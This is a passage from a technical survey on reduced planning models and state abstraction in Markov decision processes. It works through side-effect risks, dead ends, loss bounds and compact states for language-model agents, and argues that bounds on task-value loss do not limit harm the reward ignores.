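The planner made two mistakes by choosing the riskier pace and not planning for the street. Putting the slide back into the model corrects the lack of planning, but it changes the pace only if slides add enough time. Suppose each slide adds x units of time. A fast step then takes 1 + 0.1x units on average and a slow one takes 2 + 0.02x, so the fast pace is quicker when x is below 12.5. If the robot can get back onto the pavement in five units, a planner with the full model still chooses the fast pace, and the robot slides into the street as often as before. However, it now leaves at once instead of standing in traffic while it computes a route.

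That improvement is useful, but the experiments below count only risky states in which the agent has no action ready. A robot with a complete plan would therefore score zero no matter how often it slid into the street.

### Using the full model only near danger

A designer could penalize replanning in risky states to discourage the side effect. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein reject this because it helps only if a program searches through all possible reduced models, which takes too long. Like the penalty for breaking the vase, the replanning penalty never applies within a model that omits the slide.

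They use a portfolio of reduced models instead. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) had introduced the idea a year earlier, with the example of a robot that can cross open areas of a building using a simple model but may need a fuller one in a narrow corridor. A portfolio is a set of rules for deciding which outcomes to keep, such as "keep the most likely one" or "keep them all". A model selector assigns one of these rules to each state-action pair. In the simplest version, the 0/1 reduced model, every action in a given state keeps either one outcome or all of them.

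If some policy is certain to reach the goal in the full problem, then some 0/1 model preserves that certainty. This is a weak guarantee, since the full model is itself a 0/1 model in which every action keeps everything. It leaves open whether a much smaller model would do, and finding one by trial is hopeless. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 pairs, and choosing between two rules for each gives 2⁴⁰⁰ models, a number with 121 digits. The 2019 method therefore relies on a heuristic:

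1. A person names the state features that make replanning unsafe.
2. The program takes random walks of limited length through the problem to create small sample problems, and solves them.
3. From the solutions, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state.
4. Where the estimate is 0.25 or more, the planning model keeps all the outcomes of each action. Everywhere else, it keeps only the most likely one.

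The extra detail goes into the states that lead to danger, because adding it only to the dangerous state would have no effect. If the model omits the possibility that the robot slides from the pavement into the street, the planner's search never reaches the street, so the planner never uses a precise description of how the robot moves there. Once the actions on the pavement include the slide, the search reaches the street, computes an action for it, and adds the cost of being there to the cost of the steps that can end there.

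The threshold can also miss risks. At the fast pace, the pavement robot has a 10% chance of reaching the street within one step, 19% within two and 27% within three. If the samples cover only two steps, or the goal is only two steps away, the estimate stays below the 0.25 threshold and the planner ignores slides again. A lower threshold would catch some of these cases, but the planner would use the full model in more places and run more slowly.

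### Adjusting the costs instead

Saisubramanian and colleagues also proposed in 2018 to leave the outcomes out and change the costs of actions to make up for them. Let V*(s′) be the lowest expected cost from s′ in the full model, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The adjusted cost is

C′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Σ T′(s, a, s′) · V*(s′),

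where T′ is the transition function of the reduced model.

Suppose the pavement robot's next cell is 10 units of time from the goal and the street is 40. A fast step has a true expected cost of 1 + 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 40 = 14, and a slow one 2 + 0.98 · 10 + 0.02 · 40 = 12.6. In a reduced model without slides, these costs are 11 and 12, so the planner picks the fast step. The adjustment raises the fast step's own cost from 1 to 4 and the slow step's from 2 to 2.6. This brings the totals back to 14 and 12.6, so the planner picks the slow step even though its model still contains no slides. In general, as long as the goal is still reachable in the reduced model, the adjusted costs lead to the best action in every state.

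The exact adjustment requires V*, the solution to the full problem, which the designer wanted to avoid computing. The researchers approximate the adjustment by solving small sample problems and learning a formula that predicts the adjusted cost from state features. Adjusted costs can also turn negative when the model omits the better outcome. For example, an action that costs 1 and leads with equal chances to a state 2 units or 20 units from the goal has an expected cost of 12. If the model keeps only the worse outcome, the adjusted cost is 12 − 20 = −8, and a planner may repeat a loop because each pass lowers the total cost.

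Cost adjustment and the portfolio correct different mistakes. Adjusting costs makes the robot slide less often, but the robot still has no plan for when it slides, so NSE(M′) does not change. Designers can combine the two methods, and on most of the sailing problems in the 2018 paper, the combination came close to the optimal cost while keeping the time savings.

### The 2019 experiments

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared three planners over 100 simulated trials of each problem. The first kept the most likely outcome of each action, the second kept two outcomes everywhere, and the third used the 0/1 model. They called all three test domains proofs of concept.

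In the charging domain, an electric car parked for up to eight hours can charge, sell electricity back to the grid or do nothing in each half-hour step, and its owner may leave early. A state is risky if too little time is left for the car to reach the charge its owner wants. The researchers took 25 representative charging sessions from four months of records at an American university, changed the parking times to suit a car left at work, and ran them with four reward functions.

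The racetrack was a harder version of the one Pineda and Zilberstein used, with potholes, a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance that the acceleration is off by one unit. The risk features were whether the next state was a wall, a pothole or the goal, and whether the car was moving away from the goal. In the sailing domain, a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes at random. Its risk features were the difference between the boat's direction and the wind's, and whether the boat was moving away from the goal.

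The table gives the average number of risky states in which the agent had no action ready, for a selection of the problems.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes | 0/1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, range over four reward functions | 11.88–19.90 | 6.60–12.09 | 0 |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 20.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Racetrack-Square-5 | 21.20 | 16.30 | 9.03 |
| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 28.00 | 3.33 | 3.28 |
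| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 |
| Sailing, size 20, goal in the corner | 51.4 | 30.26 | 0 |
| Sailing, size 40, goal in the corner | 13.51 | 15.98 | 9.88 |
| Sailing, size 40, goal in the middle | 9.59 | 33.15 | 1.11 |
| Sailing, size 80, goal in the middle | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 |

The 0/1 model had fewer side effects than the two-outcome model in 13 of the 16 rows of results, the same number in one and more in two. The larger of those two gaps was on Racetrack-Ring-5, where the 0/1 model had 17.00 and the two-outcome model had 11.58. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the car may often have run into side effects from states below the 0.25 threshold, where the 0/1 model keeps only one outcome and the two-outcome model keeps two.

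Keeping a second outcome everywhere was not reliably safe either. On the size-40 sailing problem with the goal in the middle, it more than tripled the side effects compared with keeping one outcome. The placement of the extra outcomes seems to matter more than their number.

The next table gives costs and planning times relative to the full model. Each cell gives the lowest and highest figures for the domain.

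| | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes | 0/1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, charging | 28–39% | 27–48% | 5–11% |
| Extra cost, racetrack | 9–58% | 6–30% | 0.3–17% |
| Extra cost, sailing | 39–88% | 13–80% | 2–7% |
| Time saved, charging | 31–56% | 16–29% | 21–46% |
| Time saved, racetrack | 94–99.9% | 34–99% | 92–99.7% |
| Time saved, sailing | 76–99.8% | 40–90% | 72–97% |

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that the 0/1 model reduces side effects without much effect on running time. That is a fair conclusion when comparing it with the full model, but less so when comparing it with plain determinization. On Racetrack-Ring-5, determinization saved 99.55% of the full model's planning time and the 0/1 model saved 94.35%, so planning with the 0/1 model took more than 12 times as long (5.65% of the full model's time instead of 0.45%). In the charging problem, the 0/1 model saved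 less than half of the planning time, and a car that makes one decision every half hour may not need the saving.

On the same racetrack, the 0/1 model had more side effects than the two-outcome model but a lower extra cost (17% versus 30%). A designer who compared only cost would have chosen the 0/1 model, which more often left the car in a risky state without a plan.

The domains also provide little evidence about harm to anyone. In the charging problem the risk is failing the task, and on the racetrack and in sailing "moving away from the goal" is one of the signs of danger. A planner that gets better at the task will tend to avoid such states anyway. The experiments show that the method prepares an agent for states on a given list, which is useful, but the list was easy to write.

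### Who decides which states are dangerous

The method's main limitation is that a person has to list the states where the robot shouldn't stop. The pavement robot's full model includes the street and the exact chance of sliding into it, but doesn't mark the street as a bad place to stop. Saisubramanian's thesis summary, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making*, defines a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for a known set of risks. If nobody lists a fire exit, the program treats it like any other doorway, and if the robot blocks the exit while replanning, the program doesn't count it as a side effect.

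Describing dangerous states by their features saves the designer some work, because "in the street" covers every street on every map. But the model then needs a feature that distinguishes street from pavement, so a designer who has removed surface types to speed up planning can't express the rule.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that later programs could learn the risky features from sample problems or from human demonstrations. They also want a classifier to separate harmful side effects from harmless ones. The demonstrations would still have to include the danger in question.

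Another weakness is that D is a yes-or-no judgment, while the danger of stopping depends on how long the planner takes. A robot can probably pause safely in the street for a hundredth of a second, but not for ten seconds. Lin handles this by making planning an action, called NOP, with its own costs and transition probabilities. NOP would leave the robot where it is on the pavement, but in the street it might cause a collision at each step. At every moment the agent chooses between thinking longer and taking the best action found so far. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden places, but does have to know what can happen to a robot that stands still in each of them.

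Lin proves that finding the ideal balance is at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem. Finding it is still impractical, because the agent would also have to decide how long to spend finding it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Practical versions look only one thinking step ahead.

An agent can avoid standing still by planning while it acts, as in Pineda and Zilberstein's loop with the exception counter. Acting before the search has finished saves time, but the agent may take a wrong action that it can't undo. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) study this tradeoff in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*. They find the general problem intractable, though some special cases have efficient solutions.

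A person can also list the safe states instead of the dangerous ones. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) analyzes and improves SafeRTS, an algorithm that takes a user's test for safe states and tries to keep a backup plan for reaching one at all times. If nobody thought about a state, a planner with a list of dangerous states is allowed to stop there, whereas SafeRTS does not count it as a refuge. But "safe" here means only that the agent can probably still reach a goal, so the street could pass the test. The methods in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, which also plan while acting, guarantee this kind of safety only if the problem has certain properties.

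### Limiting the chance of leaving the plan

RFF (Robust FF) is a planner that Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes published in 2010. As Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe it, RFF computes a plan for a group of states, called an envelope, and keeps the probability of leaving it below a chosen threshold. If the agent does leave, RFF looks for a way back to states that already have an action, which is less work than planning all the way to the goal.

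The 0/1 model has no bound this definite, because its threshold only decides which outcomes go into the planning model. But RFF's bound covers only the chance of leaving the plan, not what happens afterward. If the threshold is 20%, a ten-step plan at the slow pace with no action for the street meets the requirement, because its chance of failing is 18%. The robot then ends up in the street on nearly one trip in five, and has to stop there and search for a way back. A plan with the same chance of ending up on an empty lawn would meet the requirement equally well.

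Lowering the threshold reduces the danger, but it also makes the planner prepare for harmless departures from the plan. Limiting only the chance of departures into dangerous states would be closer to what the user wants. This would require the same list of dangerous states as the 0/1 model.

### Dead ends

Research on safety in stochastic shortest path problems has mostly focused on dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that the standard form of these problems excludes such states. If the agent can't be sure of avoiding them, every policy may have infinite expected cost, in which case comparing policies by cost is pointless.

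Kolobov and colleagues offer two methods for planning when the goal may become unreachable. The first assigns a finite penalty for giving up, which suits someone deciding whether to risk a tight flight connection to a concert, since missing the concert costs the price of the ticket. The second is for dangers like death on Mount Everest, where no finite penalty seems right. The planner first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, then uses cost only to choose among policies that tie.

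The finite penalty can give actions with very different risks the same expected cost. In one example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 3, so the planner rates the two equally. With any higher penalty, it prefers the certain action. A large enough penalty gives the same policies as the infinite one, but the researchers know of no principled way to choose it in advance. A guess of 500 worked on all 21 of their test problems, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method.

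With the infinite penalty, the cost used to break ties covers only trips that reach the goal. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a later criterion that also counts the cost of failed trips, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. Even if the costs include damage, the older criterion does not count anything the agent breaks on a failed trip.

A program can find dead ends without a person's help by computing the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each state of the full model. It could have found the risky states in the car-charging experiment this way, because the car can't reach its required charge from them. This method would miss the street, because the pavement robot can walk back and finish its journey, but it would flag a robot with a flat battery in an empty corridor, which endangers nobody. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem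 with Failure Probability* (2024) adds a wider class of "attention states", from which at least one policy never reaches the goal. This class includes every state except the goal if the robot can stand still forever.

Harm that doesn't block the goal needs its own cost. In a constrained stochastic shortest path problem, the planner minimizes one cost while keeping the expected value of others below fixed limits. Suppose the pavement robot always completes ten steps, returning to the pavement after any slide, and the limit is an average of 0.5 slides per trip. Ten fast steps would average 1 slide and ten slow ones 0.2. The best policy takes three fast steps, takes the fourth at the fast pace with probability 0.75, and takes the other six slowly. Such policies have become easier to compute. The method in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and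 Trevizan, 2025) solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

The limit applies to the average, so some trips will have several slides. It also depends on the goal being reachable from every state and on the model including the slide. In a reduced model without slides, the expected number of slides is zero at any pace, so ten fast steps satisfy the limit.

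## Removing features from the state and the guarantees that remain

A designer can also shrink a planning model by removing features from the state, so that states that differ only in those features merge into one. This is the most common form of state abstraction, which maps each state s of the full model to an abstract state φ(s). The planner solves the smaller model, and in state s the robot takes the action the plan gives for φ(s). The value loss is how much less task reward the robot earns this way than it would by following the full model's best policy.

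### Choosing features by their effect on reward

*Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* (Dearden and Boutilier, 1997) describes a program that decides which features to remove. Its example is a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes-or-no features describe the situation: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella and whether the robot is wet. The reward at each step depends on only two of them.

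| | Robot dry | Robot wet |
|---|---|---|
| User has coffee | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| User has no coffee | 0.2 | 0 |

The program works as follows:

1. For each feature in the reward table, fix its value and measure how much the reward can still vary. If we know whether the user has coffee, the reward varies by at most 0.2. If we know only whether the robot is wet, it varies by 0.8. The user's coffee therefore matters more, and the program keeps it.
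2. Find the actions that change a kept feature, and also keep the features that this effect depends on. Delivering coffee works only if the robot is in the office and has coffee, so both of those features stay. Repeat until no new features turn up.
3. Remove the rest, which here means rain, umbrella and wetness. The 64 states become 8.
4. Give each merged state the midpoint of the rewards of the states in it. This is 0.9 if the user has coffee and 0.1 if not.

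Because of step 2, the smaller model is exact for the features it keeps, and only its rewards are approximate. For example, a delivery succeeds with probability 0.8 whether or not it is raining, so the program can merge rainy and dry states without changing that probability.

Which features the program keeps depends on how the designer writes down the actions. Crossing the street changes the robot's location and may also make the robot wet, and Dearden and Boutilier describe these as two independent effects. If they had combined them into one list of outcomes, the robot's new location would have appeared to depend on the rain and the umbrella, and the program would have kept both features for no benefit.

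### How much reward the robot can lose

Let δ be the largest spread of rewards within any merged state, and γ the discount factor. Dearden and Boutilier prove that the value loss is at most

γδ / (1 − γ).

The robot loses at most δ at each step after the first, and the discounted sum of those losses gives the formula. In the coffee example, δ is 0.2 and γ is 0.95, so the robot loses at most 3.8 out of a maximum total of 20.

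The actual result was much better than that. The program took about 2% of the time needed for the full problem, and it chose a best action in 63 of the 64 states. In the remaining state, it is raining and the robot could pick up an umbrella before leaving the office, but it goes straight to the shop.

This was partly luck, as Dearden and Boutilier acknowledge in a footnote. Once the user has coffee, the smaller model gives the same value to every action, since none of them takes the coffee away. The program happened to choose "deliver coffee", which does nothing at that point, but it could equally have chosen to cross the street. The robot would then have walked back and forth in the rain, with a 90% chance of getting wet each time and no way to dry off. That policy loses about 3.78, almost the maximum the bound allows.

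The bound is also an absolute amount, which may be small or large compared with the reward the robot could have received. Dearden and Boutilier consider the case where getting coffee turns out to be impossible. The only reward left is then for staying dry, which is worth 4 in total, so a loss of 3.8 would be nearly all of it.

Another version of the problem, with 2,048 states, took 1,588 seconds to solve in full. The best possible total ranged from 22.4 to 42.0, depending on the starting state. The program could produce three smaller models.

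| Abstract states | Planning time | Average loss | Largest loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.34 s | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 1.03 s | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 9.74 s | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In all three cases the largest loss came close to the bound, so the formula does not greatly overestimate the worst-case loss here. The average loss can be misleading. With 256 abstract states it is only 0.22, but the robot loses more than eight times as much from the worst starting state.

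Keeping more features never makes the bound worse, although the policy may get worse in some states. Finding the best set of features of a given size can require trying every combination, because the best single feature may not belong to the best pair. Dearden and Boutilier suggest adding features one at a time in order of their individual scores, which is fast but may miss the best set.

A designer who can't accept the loss but has the full model can still benefit from the smaller one. Planners often improve a policy step by step, so a good starting policy saves time. When Dearden and Boutilier started from the 64-state solution, they found the full model's best policy in 588 seconds instead of 1,588. The robot can also search a few steps ahead in the full model before each action, using the smaller model's values for the states where the search ends. In the coffee example, a two-step search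 would keep the robot from crossing the street for no reason, because it would include the true reward for being wet.

### Merging without any loss

If none of the removed features affects the reward, δ is zero and so is the loss. Merged states then have identical rewards and transitions, which is the strictest of five conditions for merging that Li, Walsh and Littman set out in 2006. The same researchers restate all five in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From strictest to loosest, two states may merge if they have

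1. the same reward for each action and the same chance of moving to each abstract state;
2. the same value for each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
3. the same value for each action, provided the agent acts as well as possible afterwards;
4. the same best action, with the same value;
5. the same best action.

Any two states that meet one condition also meet the ones below it. An agent that plans with any of the first four performs as well as one that plans with the full state.

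*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to reach the far end of a wide hallway. Only the agent's position along the hallway affects how long the trip will take, so a planner can drop its position across the hallway. This reduces a grid of N by M cells to a line of M cells. The smaller model can't represent a rug that covers one side of the hallway, but the rug doesn't affect how long the trip takes.

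The fifth condition is not sufficient, because merging states that share a best action can still distort decisions made in other states. Suppose waiting is the best action in both state P and state Q, and it gives a reward of 1 in P and 0 in Q. If the planner merges them with equal weight, it values the merged state at 0.5. An agent choosing between going to P and accepting a certain 0.6 will then accept the 0.6, although P is worth 1.

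Checking conditions 3 to 5 normally requires the solution to the full problem. Walsh and colleagues argue that this effort can be worthwhile if the agent will face many related tasks. Their method solves some sample tasks, identifies which features mattered in any of them, and keeps only those features for new tasks. This preserves the best policy if there are enough samples, but Walsh and colleagues warn that the kept features may not be sufficient if there are few samples or a new task is unusual.

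### Merging states with similar values

Exact conditions are of little use if no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore relax them. In their main theorem, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two states may merge if the best achievable value after each action, Q*(s, a), differs by no more than ε between them. The value loss is then at most

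2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

1. Merging changes the value of each action by at most ε / (1 − γ). Averaging over the merged states adds an error of up to ε, and the planner makes the same kind of error about the next state, the one after that and so on. With discounting, the errors add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ).
2. A single choice based on these values costs at most 2ε / (1 − γ). In the worst case, the planner underestimates the best action by the full error and overestimates the action it chooses by the same amount.
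3. The agent may make such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the previous figure by 1 / (1 − γ), which gives the theorem.

The highest total reward is 1 / (1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once it reaches that value, which happens when ε is at least (1 − γ) / 2.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total | Bound on loss at ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes empty |
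|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in a state where the maximum total of 10 is achievable is guaranteed at least 8. At γ = 0.99, the maximum total is 100 but the theorem allows a loss of 200, so it guarantees nothing, even though the merged states' values differ by at most 1/10,000 of that maximum. A higher discount factor gives more weight to the distant future, so small errors can accumulate over more steps.

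The loss can be small even when the bound guarantees little or nothing. Abel and colleagues ran experiments at γ = 0.95 on five simulated problems. In one, a taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, they could merge some of the taxi problem's states without losing any value, although the bound at those settings allows a loss of 16 to 20 out of a possible 20. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply. They explain that the taxi receives no reward unless it completes its task, so losing one essential distinction between states can leave it with no reward at all. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

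These experiments measured how much merging is possible, not how much time it saves, since the researchers first solved each full problem to know which states to merge. The result also depended on the order in which they considered the states, because state A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, without A being within ε of C. Abel's thesis lists an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing the range of values into intervals of width d and merging states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. This method has a bound of the same form.

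### Merging states with similar rewards and transitions

A designer who hasn't solved the full problem can still compare the immediate reward of each action and the chance that it leads to each abstract state. If these differ by no more than ε between merged states, the bound that Abel and colleagues prove is

2ε · (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of states in the full model. For a problem with 450 states, like the box robot's, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 give a bound of about 8,100 out of a possible 10. To bring it down to 2, as in the previous theorem, the designer would need an ε of about 0.0000025.

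The bound is so weak partly because of how it measures differences. Each transition probability may be off by ε, so the proof adds up an error of ε for every state the action could lead to. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, instead limit the total difference across all the next abstract states. For a task of H steps, let η_R be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and η_P the largest total difference in their transition probabilities. The smaller model's estimate of a policy's value is then off by at most

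H · η_R + ½ · H² · η_P.

If both differences are 0.01 and the task has 10 steps, this comes to 0.6. A policy chosen with the smaller model can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most twice that, or 1.2 out of a possible 10. The formula no longer depends on the number of states, but the merged states have to meet a stricter condition.

Long tasks remain a problem because the bound grows with the square of the task's length. With 100 steps, the same differences give an error of up to 51 and a loss of up to 102 out of 100. Kandemir and Çelikok show that their bound is tight up to a constant factor. The loss in some tasks does grow this fast, so a better proof could not remove the growth.

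Even close similarity doesn't guarantee a perfect policy. In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) prove that for any nonzero tolerance there is an MDP in which the smaller model leads to some loss. But the smaller model can also help an agent learn how its environment works faster. In their analysis, the number of steps the agent needs grows with the square of the number of abstract states rather than full states.

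Some of the loss also depends on how the agent turns the abstract policy back into actions in the full model. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) studies this step for bisimulation, a related way of deciding which states behave alike, and proves that a smarter translation method has strictly better guarantees than a naive one.

### Models trained to predict value

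An agent can learn its model from experience, using a neural network that compresses its observations into an internal state. The training objective, rather than a designer, then determines which features that state records. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its model to predict the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position and the move that its own search would choose. The training does not require the internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

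Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver gave this idea a formal definition in 2020, under the name "value equivalence". It starts from a set of policies and a set of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Let r be the reward and T the transition function under a given policy, and let r̂ and T̂ be what the learned model predicts. The model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every value function v in the two sets,

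r̂(s) + γ Σ T̂(s, s′) · v(s′) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) · v(s′).

A model passes the test if looking one step ahead gives the same expected value in the model as in reality. It can pass even if it predicts the wrong next state. Suppose a push leads with equal chances to a state worth 10 or a state worth 20. A model in which the push always leads to a third state, worth 15, gives the same average and so passes, although the push never leads to that state in reality.

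A second value function can expose the error. Suppose it assigns 1 to the first state, where a vase is broken, and 0 to the other two. The true average is 0.5, but the model predicts 0, so it fails. Fewer models pass as the designer adds policies and value functions, and if the sets contain every policy and every value function, only a model with the true rewards and transitions passes.

If the sets contain every policy the planner will consider and each policy's true value function, the learned model gives all those policies their correct values, and the planner will choose the best of them for the task. The guarantee covers only the value functions in the sets, so the model can omit or misrepresent anything that doesn't affect them without increasing the training error.

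Training a model to predict everything it observes can also lead to bad decisions. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions partly for the information they provide. When such an agent learns its abstraction by predicting observations, it can prefer a worse action just because that action produces many different observations. In the worst case, its losses grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

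Kandemir and Çelikok also consider agents that predict only their own abstract states. These predictions are easy when an abstraction merges too many states. With a single abstract state, they are always correct, so the agent cannot tell from its own data that it has merged states in which different actions are best. Judging every candidate abstraction by how well it predicts task value avoids this problem. An existing algorithm called GOLF does this, and Kandemir and Çelikok show that it learns to act well under certain conditions, including that a correct abstraction is among the candidates.

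### Compact states for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually chooses each action after rereading a record of everything it has observed and done. This record serves as its state and gets longer with every step. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki et al., 2026) replaces the record with a short summary. After each step, a small Python program writes a new summary from the previous summary, the agent's last action and the new observation. The agent then discards the raw text.

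A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes and revises these programs. A candidate passes if, on a set of training tasks, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as it does with the full record and reads fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than it does with a simple initial program. Among the candidates that pass, the search favors those that give the agent shorter input.

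The researchers consider stricter tests. One would require the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full record. Another would require nearly the same success rate, so even a large improvement would fail. They prove that any program that passes the first test also passes the second, and that any program that passes the second also passes their own test at the same tolerance. Their test therefore accepts the most programs and allows the shortest summaries. It also lets the agent change how it carries out a task, as long as it still succeeds about as often.

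They tested the method on six types of household task and four types of science task, all in simulated text environments. The table shows results for five of these ten types, measured on tasks that the search had not used.

| Task type | Tokens per step, full record | Tokens per step, summary | Success, full record | Success, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 281 | 82 | 100% | 96% |
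| Heat an object and place it | 555 | 172 | 74% | 85% |
| Place two objects | 430 | 402 | 90% | 86% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 50% | 44% |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | 42% | 75% |

Over three runs of all the tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the summaries (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The individual rows are less reliable. The drop in classification is one more failure in 16 tasks. On the forces tasks, the success rate of the agent with the full record ranged from 42% to 92% across runs, so the apparent gain there is probably noise.

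These summaries have no theorem like those above to limit the loss on a new task, and the 90% requirement applies only to the 6 to 32 training tasks of each type. But the method doesn't need a full model or its solution, neither of which is available for a language model acting in a text environment.

The summaries are also easy to inspect, because a person can read the code to see what it keeps. This is much harder with the internal state of a neural network such as MuZero's. For picking up and placing an object, the program records where the agent is, which containers it has searched, where the target is, whether the agent is holding anything and which phase of the task it has reached. But the search checks only success and length, so it does not favor programs that record that the agent left a cupboard open.

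## Why a small loss in task value does not limit harm

The theorems on removing features compare two policies by how much task reward they earn. This comparison excludes harm that the reward does not measure, so a robot can lose no task reward and still do any amount of damage.

### Two routes around a table

Suppose the box robot has to push a box past a table and can go left or right. Both routes take six pushes, and every push succeeds and takes one unit of time. The left route crosses only bare floor. Three pushes on the right route cross a rug, and each of those does 10 units of harm. The full model records the box's position and the type of floor under it. The floor type affects neither the task reward, which is −1 for every push, nor how the box moves.

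A designer now removes the floor type from the model. The merged states give the same reward for every action and lead to the same next positions, so the abstraction is exact. The reward spread δ is zero, so the bound on value loss, γδ / (1 − γ), is also zero. The bound is correct, because the robot needs six pushes whichever way it goes.

The left route does 0 units of harm and the right route does 30. The planner assigns both routes the same value, so whether the rug gets dirty depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program takes the first of several equally good actions, the rug stays clean on every trip when the programmer has listed "left" first, and gets dirty on every trip when "right" comes first. If the rug is an antique and each push over it does 10,000 units of harm, the right route does 30,000, but the bound is still zero.

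The same is true of any guarantee that depends only on task rewards and transitions. Multiplying all the harms by a thousand does not change such a guarantee, so no formula based on value loss alone can limit harm.

In this room, the designer could protect the rug without adding pushes by setting the planner to go left when routes tie. Suppose instead that the bare route takes seven pushes, one more than the route across the rug. A guarantee that the robot loses less than one push would then ensure that it crosses the rug, since no other route is fast enough. Adding the floor type back to the model wouldn't help, because the full model's best policy for the task also crosses the rug. Value loss is measured against that policy, so a robot that loses no value still crosses the rug.

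Merging states by value can discard even more. In *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Gaebler and colleagues (2021) group states with similar cost-to-go, which is the cost remaining until the task is done. They prove that their algorithm almost surely converges to within 2ε / (1 − γ) of the best value, where ε is the largest difference allowed within a group. In the room with two six-push routes, a cell three pushes from the goal has the same cost-to-go on either side of the table, so the algorithm can put a rug cell and a bare cell in one group. Boutilier and colleagues note that researchers often judge an approximate abstraction by how much the values within each group differ, a standard this group meets perfectly because its two cells have the same value.

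### Putting the harm into the reward

Suppose the designer subtracts the harm from the reward, so that a push gives −1 on bare floor and −11 on the rug. States that differ only in floor type now have different rewards, and δ rises from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.95, the bound on value loss becomes 190, or 190,000 for the antique rug. The actual loss is no more than 30 for the ordinary rug, because the robot makes only three pushes over it. Even so, the designer can now tell from the bound that removing the floor type could cause a large loss.

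If the designer removes the rug from the model anyway, the robot may still cross it. In Abel and colleagues' framework, the reward of an abstract state is a weighted average over the states it merges, with any weights that add up to 1. If the designer assumes that each position has a rug in one home out of a hundred, each push has a reward of -1.1 on both routes, so the routes tie again. The expected harm is 0.6 units per trip on either route, but the actual harm in this home is 30 on the route that crosses the rug and 0 on the other.

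With the floor type restored, the planner goes left. But a combined reward still lets it trade harm for time. Suppose that on a longer job, one plan takes 40 pushes and does no harm, while another takes 10 pushes and does 30 units of harm. Both total 40, so the planner ranks them equally. A guarantee on the total limits harm only indirectly: if a policy's total is at most B above the best possible total, its harm can't exceed the best total plus B. Here that limit is 40 units of harm even when B is zero, so a designer who wants a tighter one has to count harm separately.

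### What a limit on harm requires

The merging technique can limit harm if the designer names a harm function, which gives the harm of each action in each state, and includes it in the test for merging. The formula by Kandemir and Çelikok for errors in predicted reward carries over, because its logic applies to any quantity that adds up over steps. Let η_h be the largest difference in harm between merged states for the same action, η_P the largest total difference in their transition probabilities, and h the most harm a single action can do. For a policy that uses only the abstract state, the predicted harm over H steps is off by at most

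H · η_h + ½ · H² · η_P · h.

Without the floor type, η_h is 10 and the error over six pushes could be 60, which is the most harm six pushes could do. Including the floor type makes η_h and η_P both zero, so the prediction is exact. If the model distinguishes rugs from bare floor but merges cheap rugs (8 units per push) with better ones (10 units), the prediction is off by at most 12. The planner can then minimize time subject to a limit on predicted harm, and the real harm will exceed that limit by at most 12.

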